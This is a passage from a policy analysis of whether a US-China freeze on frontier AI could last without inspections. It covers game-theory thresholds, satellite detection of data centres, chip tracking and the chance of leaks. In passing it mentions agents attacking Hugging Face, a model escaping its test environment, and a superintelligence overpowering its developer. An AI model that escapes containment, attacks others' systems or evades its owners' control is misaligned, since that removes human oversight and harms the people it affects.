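Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, connects this suspicion to AI. He told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. He thinks the "unequal treaties" China signed in the 19th century have made its officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development or leave it in the second tier. Of the analysts quoted here, he comes closest to describing the Chinese case against a freeze in place.

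NIPP (2026), an American think tank that specialises in nuclear strategy, argues that China strongly favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. NIPP expects that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compares the cheating it expects from China with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

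The two readings conflict less if China's attitude depends on the type of agreement. A country that is behind should welcome rules that slow only the leader, or a common ceiling that it has not yet reached, and should resist a freeze that stops its own progress. But if it could cheat without being detected, a freeze at current levels would in practice slow only the leader. Weak verification could therefore make a freeze more attractive to a Chinese government that planned to cheat and less attractive to Washington. A Chinese government that meant to comply would gain nothing from weak verification, because it would still be in second place and would also have to worry about American cheating.

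People disagree about whether Chinese concern about safety is sincere. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, considers it a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". The documents for DeepSeek's V4 model give his view some support, because they omitted safeguards that are common in American labs. But the writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that people at Chinese research institutes and technology companies brought up AI safety without prompting, which former Biden officials had led him not to expect. The researchers and companies he visited would not decide on a freeze, however.

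Bharath Reddy, of the Takshashila Institution in India, thinks the Chinese and US governments want advanced AI too much to limit its development. In the Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, he expects any cooperation to cover incident reports, shared testing methods and rules on who may use the most dangerous models. Events since September fit this forecast well.

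### What the two governments have agreed

| Agreement | What it commits each side to | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No; launch procedures are secret |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Meetings to exchange views on risks and benefits | Yes, by attending |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A line of communication for AI incidents | It can check that the line works, but rarely that the other government reports everything |
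| Military understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | No; there is no published text |

The first of these dates from President Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima, and appears in both governments' written accounts. Trump and Xi agreed in October 2025 to "work together" on AI, and in May 2026 they discussed a formal dialogue but did not finalize it. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, established the dialogue in New York on 20 September.

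Later that week, the White House said in its fact sheet on the summit that the dialogue was meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording. Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their own models.

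Shared testing methods could eventually help a freeze, because a limit on capability needs tests that both sides accept. But Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University warns that the data used to monitor safety look much like the data used to improve models. The Economist suggests that the two countries could adopt common tests and keep their results to themselves. This would protect their secrets, but neither side could tell whether the other had exceeded a limit.

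In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers the channel's modesty an advantage, since the two sides need only recognise that they share a weakness and don't have to trust each other first. But earlier hotlines have been unreliable. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

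A government could also keep quiet about an embarrassing incident. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July became public, but it had an outside victim. If a model escaped its test environment but stayed within its developer's network, a rival would probably never hear of it.

The November understanding on military decisions is weaker still. Bessent announced it in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. He described it once as requiring people to take part in any military decision that AI makes, and once as requiring a person's involvement before any *major* military operation begins. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did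 not mention military decisions.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. An enemy watching an attack could not reliably tell whether a person had approved it. Both militaries also have reasons to keep the wording vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and the Pentagon announced plans in September for a new command to expand its use of AI and drones.

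These agreements show that Washington and Beijing will accept promises they can't check, at least when the promises require little of them. Neither government had to give up a capability it wanted or slow down any company. The agreements are therefore a poor guide to an unverified freeze, in which each side would give up something valuable and depend on its rival to do the same.

### How far could these positions move?

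Both governments have changed course quickly before. The Trump administration abandoned its hands-off approach to AI in 2026, after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at hacking for public release. The new capability seems to have mattered more than any change in the American lead over China. China went from refusing to discuss safety in Geneva to joining a regular dialogue. Ding expects real momentum on AI agreements only after a "tragic accident", just as global standards followed the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters.

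The two countries' positions may also change with the size of the American lead. Trump has openly based his reluctance on that lead, and much of the Chinese resistance is to being stuck in second place. If China caught up, both objections would lose their force, because a freeze would hold the two countries at the same level. If the lead grew, Beijing might become more interested in limits, as McGuire expects, but by Trump's reasoning Washington would have even less cause to agree.

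## Would anyone comply if cheating could not be seen?

Suppose the United States and China signed a freeze in place with no inspectors, satellites, informants or any other way to detect cheating. Neither would fear getting caught, so any compliance would have to come from other motives.

### When a secret lead is the best outcome

Gan's baseline payoffs give a discouraging answer. They present each government with this choice:

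| | The rival complies | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each government does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both advance, and each ends up with 1.0 when it could have had 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. More trust would not help, because a government gains 0.7 by cheating an honest rival and only 0.4 by racing a dishonest one.

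Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show what produces this result. In their model, two identical countries each develop artificial general intelligence at a cautious or an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A cautious country has a chance x of beating an accelerating one, and if either accelerates, both suffer damage c. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when:

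(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left side is 2.4. Both countries accelerate if the shared damage is below 2.4, but if it is higher, each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

### When a lone breakout is too dangerous

The same change can happen with Gan's payoffs. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if only one country advances, and treats breakout as the most attractive outcome throughout. A breakout that goes well is worth 4.2, which is 1.7 more than complying, and one that ends in catastrophe is worth −0.8, which is 3.3 less. Complying becomes more attractive than breakout when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1.7 / (1.7 + 3.3), or 34%.

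Above 34%, a government that expects its rival to comply prefers to comply too. If it expects the rival to race, it does better to race as well, since at 34% racing is then worth 1.0 and complying is worth 0.46. Both governments complying is therefore a stable outcome, and so is both racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and one who doubts the others does better to chase a rabbit alone.

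How confident a government must be that its rival will comply depends on the danger. In the table, Gan's other values are unchanged, and a race is assumed to be always at least as dangerous as a lone breakout.

| Chance of catastrophe: lone breakout / race | Breakout | Race | Waiting | How likely the rival's compliance must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% (Gan's baseline) | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Even certainty is not enough |
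| 34% / 40% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 100% |
| 40% / 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% / 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 60% / 60% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 70% / 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |

At 70%, a government gains nothing by advancing, even if it knows its rival is cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for companies. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high, and either is stable in between.

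The 34% threshold depends on how much a government wants control. It falls to 20% if full control is worth 2 instead of 4, and rises to 43% if full control is worth 8. It never exceeds 55% as long as the freeze leaves each side with half the control. An unequal split matters more. If the freeze leaves the leader with 70% of control and the follower with 30%, a breakout stops being worthwhile for the leader at 20% and for the follower at 48%. The follower therefore has to be much more frightened than the leader does before it will comply.

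*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives much lower thresholds. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. With Gan's values, a failed breakout is only about twice as bad as a successful one is good, which accounts for most of the difference. A government that took human extinction seriously would probably use a ratio higher than two.

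The essay also correctly finds that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, since the threshold concerns a government whose rival is complying. But the worse losing would be, the more confident a government needs to be that its rival will comply. If waiting were worth −1 instead of 0.4 in the 40% row, the required chance of compliance would rise from 67% to 87%.

The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that unevenly matched sides may need more fear of a catastrophe, but less trust in each other, to pause. When the sides are evenly matched, the model's formulas produce a stag hunt if a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When the leader would win three times out of four, the range narrows to between 2.9 and 3.9. Above 3.9, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. The follower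 would still have to know that the leader feared a catastrophe that much.

Nobody knows whether the real risk of catastrophe is above or below the threshold. For a single country developing AI at full speed, Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe as the upper end of a range and 25% as a lower value. A government could expect to gain from a breakout at 25% but not at 75%.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

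Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger is high whenever a race seems worth winning. They grant the two assumptions behind the usual case for racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. They then list three dangers that follow:

- A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the project before it is finished.
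- The developer might lose control of the system, and a system able to defeat a great power's military could also defeat its owner.
- Whoever controlled the system at home could escape every check on their power.

The second danger matters most for an unseen breakout. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up. But developers are also most likely to lose control when growth is very fast, so the risk of catastrophe rises with the potential advantage.

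Their example gives each country a payoff of 10 if both cooperate, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it cooperates alone. With these payoffs, a government should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

Two of the three dangers matter less if cheating can't be seen. A rival can't attack a project it doesn't know about, although it might attack on suspicion. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, but this case assumes it is possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of preventive war and of dictators at home. A dictatorship, however, mainly endangers people outside the project, and those who would gain the power may not consider it a drawback. A reader commenting on *The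 AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that an individual leader might gamble on superintelligence in the hope of escaping death from old age.

A bigger problem is that a freeze at present levels also bans small advances. A government could secretly train a model a few months ahead of its permitted one and use it for hacking or weapons design. The risk of catastrophe from that step might be far below 34%, so the temptation to cheat would return. After several such steps, a government could be close to the dangerous level without having decided to approach it. The argument that racing is self-defeating is therefore much stronger for a ban on superintelligence than for a freeze.

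### Guessing what the other side fears

If the danger is high enough for a stag hunt, the freeze depends on what each government thinks the other believes. Suppose both privately put the risk of a lone breakout at 40%, so each will comply only if it is at least 67% sure the other will. Each expects an unafraid rival to cheat, but is 80% sure the other is equally frightened. If every frightened government complied, that 80% would be enough for both to comply.

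But a frightened rival may also doubt that the other side is frightened. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that a frightened Beijing mistakes it for an unafraid government and advances to protect itself. Washington's estimate of Chinese compliance is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so Washington should advance. The freeze fails even though both governments fear a breakout and would prefer to comply.

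Abraham and colleagues leave this problem out by assuming that both countries share one assessment of the risk. They conclude that cooperation needs ways to make that assessment common knowledge, meaning each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Roussel and colleagues also use a single value for the harm a catastrophe would do to each side, but expect differing beliefs to affect the result.

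Public statements of fear can't settle whether a government would comply, because one planning to cheat would also say it was frightened. Statements that suggest a lack of fear are easier to believe. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" gives Beijing some reason to doubt that Washington is afraid, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering" gives Washington some reason to doubt that Beijing is. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay accompanying the work of Roussel and colleagues, argues from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

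*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the role of trust in a model of two companies. Each company prefers to stop if the other stops, but fears that its rival may be a type that never will. With low trust, both companies always race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, rational companies very probably stop.

In this model, companies can be less likely to stop when they see more of what their rivals are doing. A company that can find out fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Companies that see less have more reason to stop without waiting. This is some of the best theoretical support for an unverified freeze, but the model treats stopping as irreversible, whereas a government could secretly restart training.

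### Not knowing who is ahead

If states could not see cheating at all, they also would not know how far ahead or behind they were. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each trade safety against speed while developing a dangerous military technology. It compares races in which each state knows both sides' capabilities with races in which each knows only its own.

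States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close take more risks to win. Overall, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. With a lag of seven to nine months, the United States and China could count as close or far apart, depending on how much one believes such a lead is worth.

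Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961, Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with 40 in the United States. Under a freeze, a government that wrongly suspected a rival of cheating could respond by starting its own secret programme, which would then give the rival reason to suspect it.

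Neither state in this model can stay out of the race, so the model is more useful for judging how dangerous a failed freeze would be than whether the freeze would fail. *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows states to hold back. It finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader.

### Fear of future retaliation

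Governments that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to comply. According to the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, players in a prisoner's dilemma can keep cooperating if they expect to play indefinitely and care enough about the future. Each complies because the other would otherwise retaliate in later rounds, and the loss of cooperation would outweigh the gain from cheating.

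A government can retaliate only if it knows that its rival cheated. If it cannot observe the rival's training, it finds out only when the rival uses the new system, so a "round" lasts as long as a breakout can stay hidden. Whether the government can still respond by then depends on how decisive the new system is.

Abraham and colleagues include this problem by letting the race end for good in any round. Suppose the gain from accelerating is 2.4, as before, and the shared damage is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Until the race ends, mutual restraint is worth 0.2 a round more than mutual acceleration, and accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 0.5 more. If both countries respond to cheating by accelerating for ever, then under their formula restraint survives as long as the chance of the race ending in a given round is below about 41%. A 10% annual chance is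 low enough if cheating is detected within a year. If detection takes five years, the chance over that period rises to 41%, which is about the limit for restraint to survive.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that the folk theorem doesn't apply to superintelligence because, beyond some level of capability, the leader improves so quickly that everyone else gives up and the game ends. The theorem can account for a game that might end by accident, but here a player can choose to end it by winning. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that repeated play worsens the rivalry between the United States and China, although adding cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

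The objection is convincing if a breakout leads straight to permanent control, but some breakouts would not. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader doesn't react. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen system after about a year, but then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, after 39.6 months. The follower's secret lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it during the pause, for instance to disable the leader's data centres.

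A breakout by the United States would be harder to answer than one by China, because the United States starts ahead and has more compute. The threat of retaliation is therefore more likely to restrain China than the United States. This is a problem for the freeze because Beijing already suspects it of locking in American superiority.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* also argues that governments should cheat even if they can't estimate the probabilities. Its rule is to choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. A government that complies might regret it forever if its rival wins, while one that cheats risks only sanctions or a limited attack. A reader replied that if the cheat might also lose control of its AI, there may be no temptation to cheat. Gan's values support this reply, because the regret rule favours complying once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 44%, assuming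 a lone breakout and a race are equally dangerous. The conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, although the essay says it doesn't.

### Reasons for complying that come from home

A government might also comply for reasons unrelated to its rival, such as saving money. In Gan's baseline, advancing costs 0.8 and a breakout is worth 0.7 more than complying. If secrecy raised the cost of advancing to 1.5, a breakout would be worth no more than complying. A secret programme would have to hide its chips and electricity use from its own public, and it couldn't sell its models to customers. That might well double the cost for a company, but a government that saw a chance of lasting military superiority would probably accept that.

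Domestic law would restrain companies more reliably than it would restrain the governments that enforce it. If Congress wrote the freeze into law, an American company that broke it would risk prosecution, and its lawyers and investors would have their own reasons to object. China could impose similar rules on its companies. But either government could exempt a classified programme, and courts can't easily stop a programme they don't know about. NIPP's contrast between law-abiding American companies and evasive Chinese ones may therefore overstate how reliably the United States would comply, because a government could break the freeze itself without any company breaking the law.

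Public opinion favours restraint, at least in the United States. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In polling cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Such views could push a president to sign a freeze and would make a breakout embarrassing if it were exposed. But voters can't punish cheating they don't know about, and many might forgive it if they believed China had cheated first.

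The strongest domestic obstacle to cheating is probably that the people doing the work could expose it. Suppose a secret programme employed 300 of the researchers whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to progress, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in any year. The chance of a leak would be 26% in the first year and 59% over three years. With 5,000 staff, a leak within a year would be almost certain.

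Those odds are only an illustration, and a government can improve them by choosing loyal people, isolating them and threatening severe punishment. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme from closed cities that were missing from most maps. American secrecy looks harder to maintain, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI firms have publicly asked for help in slowing the frontier. Some of them might refuse to join a breakout, or might tell the press about it. Chinese researchers would take a greater personal risk by doing so, so Washington has less reason than Beijing to rely on leaks. AI also weakens this safeguard on both sides, because a programme that uses AI agents for most of its research needs fewer people who might talk.

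## How much can rivals see without inspections?

Under a freeze without inspections, the United States and China could still use satellites and informants to watch each other, and would probably watch more closely than before. They would clearly see large data centres being built, but would see very little of how finished ones were used.

### Buildings, power and cooling

Rivals can already see a good deal in commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that at a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can pick out a large site's main halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment. A series of images also shows how fast construction is going. In April 2025, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of its data centre at Ajman were complete, but an image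 taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

The cooling-based method that Epoch AI used at Horinger gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis. The published figure was 300 megawatts. The method estimates how much power the site could use, not how much it is using.

Most large data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and much of the work happens in the open. If a breakout needed a new site of that size, a rival would probably have many months of warning before training began.

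Satellites are much less useful once a data centre is built. They can't see the chips, and the only visible activity may be the cars in the car park. New thermal satellites may help a little by showing how much heat a site gives off, which would suggest how busy it is but not what it is computing. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can look ordinary.

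### The smallest cluster a rival would probably find

In the most specific published estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that they think outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody deliberately hides them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. Sites a tenth that size are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and hotels.

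A computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed four smaller ones. That is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how many warehouses and factories the program would wrongly flag when searching a whole country. This may be why the Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic about finding unknown sites.

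How much rivals can see also depends on how many data centres they have to check. A 2023 estimate put the number worldwide above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, few enough for an intelligence service to examine one by one. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents by actively concealing the site, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They caution that their 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

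The threshold is based on power and cooling, so the amount of computing power that fits under it depends on the chips. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's site at Horinger imply about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site with the same equipment would have fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. China would therefore find it harder than the United States to hide a given amount of computing power, unless it used smuggled American chips.

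Even so, the smallest cluster that a rival could expect to find is big enough for a serious breakout. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could train most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models in under four months each, though a secret programme would need more computing power for experiments.

### Why a cheat may not need a hidden site

In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), the same two researchers conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They assume that inspectors already control every known data centre, so a cheat would have to train the model elsewhere. That assumption doesn't hold in a freeze without inspections, because both countries would keep running hundreds of known data centres for their customers, and either could use one of them to train a forbidden model.

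Such a run could be a tiny part of a site's activity. Epoch AI's comparisons imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 10,000 would be less than 1% of it. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to tell what chips are doing from power use and similar measurements, even with equipment inside the data centre. Satellites collect much less information than that equipment would.

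Outside observation is therefore better for checking limits on building data centres than limits on how they are used. Washington could see that China was adding an unusual amount of capacity, but could rarely tell what China was doing with the capacity it had.

### Following chips, models and people

The supply of chips is easier to follow than their use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which could still be nearly as big as Colossus 2.

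Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because so few companies are involved in making chips. Tracking helps Washington more than Beijing, since the United States can ask its own chip designers and its partners abroad for sales records. But it would miss many of the chips that matter most. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is alone enough for 130 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that China makes for itself are also hard to count from abroad.

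Rivals would also notice within days if a company released a model much better than the freeze should allow. Scher lists tests for unexplained gains in ability as one possible way to check a research ban. Evidence from released models is most useful against companies that cheat for profit, since a government could keep its new model secret.

People, such as informants and defectors, are almost the only source of information about a rival's research on algorithms. They can reveal things that satellites can't. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, and knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of about eight H100s, a size that was enough to develop many past innovations. The United States could encourage informants and defectors without China's consent, for example by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewards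 modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Nobody knows how often rivals would detect a breakout through outside observation. To judge whether a freeze could last without inspections, it helps to ask how often they would need to detect one.

### How likely must discovery be?

Gan compares the value of complying with the value of gambling on cheating. Suppose evidence of a breakout turns up at an average of m discoveries a month, and the other side has w months to respond before it is too late to restore its position. The chance of a discovery within those w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

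In Gan's baseline, complying is worth 2.5. A breakout is worth 3.2 if nobody discovers it in time. If the other side does discover it, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat ends up in a contested race worth 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5), which is 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (xi). It measures how tempting a breakout is, and the condition for deterrence is:

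m ≥ ξ / w

To deter a breakout, rivals need only a 32% chance of discovering it in time, because a successful breakout is worth just 0.7 more than complying, while getting caught is worth 1.5 less. If rivals have 12 months to discover the breakout, an average rate of one discovery every 31 months is enough.

This condition concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee safety. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than Gan assumes, would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. To cut that chance to 10%, the other side would need to make a discovery about every five months on average.

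### Why the window shrinks

Gan defines the window for a breakout by the follower as the time the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level, minus any time the leader needs to restart. This window is 12 months at the start of the freeze.

During a freeze on training, both countries can still add chips and use them to run existing models for customers. In the model of the freeze, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap in ability to close but more computing power, so it catches up faster and the leader has less time to react.

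Gan assumes that the two countries jointly pay for monitoring, but the deterrence condition also applies if discoveries come from spies and satellites. The last two columns below, calculated for this reference, show how often discoveries would have to occur to meet that condition, and the chance of finding a breakout in time if discoveries occurred every 24 months on average.

| Months since the freeze began | Response window in months | Longest average time between discoveries that still deters | Chance of timely discovery at one every 24 months |
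|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 39% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 months | 35% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 30% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 26% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 21% |

With one discovery every 24 months, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383 × 24, or 9.2 months. The window falls below that at about month 10, and from then on the follower expects to gain by cheating. With one discovery every 18 months, deterrence would last until month 19, and with one every 12 months, until about month 30. With one every 36 months, it would fail from the start.

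These dates assume that the leader can restart immediately. If it needs two months to reassemble its teams and clear its chips of other work, the 24-month rate stops deterring at about month 3.

The 24-month rate is only an assumption, but the conditions that would produce it can be calculated. At the earlier one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a leak per person, leaks would expose a secret programme of 500 people once every 24 months on average. They would expose a programme of 300 people once every 40 months, too rarely to deter by themselves. If satellites and intercepted messages together independently exposed the smaller programme once every 60 months, the combined rate would be once every 24 months.

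### How firm is month 10?

The date is sensitive to how quickly the follower's computing power grows. ServerNews reported a forecast for China that implies a doubling in about a year, half as fast as Gan assumes. In a rough calculation with the same equations, this slower growth and Gan's other values give a window that starts at 13.3 months and is still about 9.4 months after two years. One discovery every 24 months would then deter China for about two years.

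Stronger Chinese research would have the opposite effect. In the earlier case where the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, Gan finds a window of only 9.1 months at the start and 5.9 after a year. The 24-month rate would then be slightly too low from the first day. But that case assumes a lag of six months, and China's actual lag of seven to nine months would lengthen the window again. Month 10 is a reasonable central figure, but the true date could easily be a year earlier or later.

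All these dates are also later than they should be, because the model ignores any benefit a cheat gains before discovery. Gan notes that in reality a late discovery would hurt the cheat less than an early one, so deterrence requires more frequent discoveries than the formula gives.

### What if the discovery is wrong, or secret?

Gan assumes that every discovery is true and public, but evidence from satellites and informants is often neither. An unusual rise in a data centre's power use might come from a breakout or a popular new product, and a defector might exaggerate to win asylum.

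False alarms could end a freeze that both sides were honouring. If convincing false evidence appeared once every five years on average, and each case led to a restart of training, a 36-month freeze would have a 45% chance of collapsing by mistake. False alarms also weaken deterrence, since a government that expects an accusation whatever it does has less to lose by cheating. Each side could reduce this risk by waiting for stronger evidence, but that would leave less time to respond to real cheating.

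A government with good evidence of cheating may not want to publish it, because doing so may reveal how it found out and make the next violation harder to detect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe this "disclosure dilemma" in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. If an informant told Washington that China was cheating, Washington could protect the informant by quietly restarting its own training instead of going public. But if China then discovered the American programme, the restart would look like an unprovoked violation.

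### Would the other side really restart?

The risk of discovery deters a government from cheating only if it expects a response. In Gan's baseline, the threat to restart training is credible because a contested race is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. This result depends largely on the danger of a race, which Gan sets at 40%. If the danger exceeded about 53% and the other values stayed the same, restarting would be worse than waiting, and a government that discovered a breakout would do better to tolerate it.

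Fear of AI makes a government less willing to attempt a breakout, but it also weakens compliance by making governments less willing to respond to one. A freeze is most at risk when a breakout looks fairly safe for the country attempting it but a two-sided race looks disastrous, because that country can then cheat in the belief that its rival is too frightened to respond.

Gan finds this problem in the simulations' more dangerous scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat of a race becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made racing less dangerous. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement stops being workable soon after month 10.

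### Which side is more exposed?

A follower that cheats must catch up before it can get ahead, which gives the leader time to react, whereas a leader that cheats extends its lead immediately. In Gan's main example, the follower nevertheless has a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. With one discovery every 24 months, that would be enough to deter the leader throughout the freeze.

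The assumption is generous, because the leader's computing power would also grow. Gan tests a version in which a breakout becomes decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in the first 12 months without a freeze. The follower's window then shrinks to 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 after two. At one discovery every 24 months, the leader would be deterred only until about month 6, and the follower until month 10. If a decisive breakout required 18 months of progress instead, the leader would be deterred until about month 17. Which side would stop being deterred first depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which nobody knows.

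The two countries also can't see each other equally well. Chinese analysts can read American building permits, company filings and newspapers, and American AI workers have publicly criticised their employers. American analysts have fewer such sources in China. But the leading American labs have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, so a secret training run would be a much smaller share of their normal computing and harder to notice. Beijing also couldn't tell whether an American lab was secretly breaking the freeze or just taking the usual time to release a model.

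On balance, China would be more exposed to American cheating than the United States would be to Chinese cheating, even though China might learn of a breakout sooner. Washington would probably feel just as exposed, because it can see less of what happens inside China and expects China to cheat.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspections could relieve many of these worries, and both sides might be better off with them. But governments tend to refuse them, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see things that would help defeat it in a war. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the other side may therefore make the inspected state feel unsafe, and in some cases no level of access satisfies both.

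Coe and Vaynman cite Iraq as one example. After the 1991 Gulf War, its government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They conclude that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had anything to hide. The obstruction left other countries unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, and this doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

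Their model also shows when an agreement can work without inspections. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λB − k

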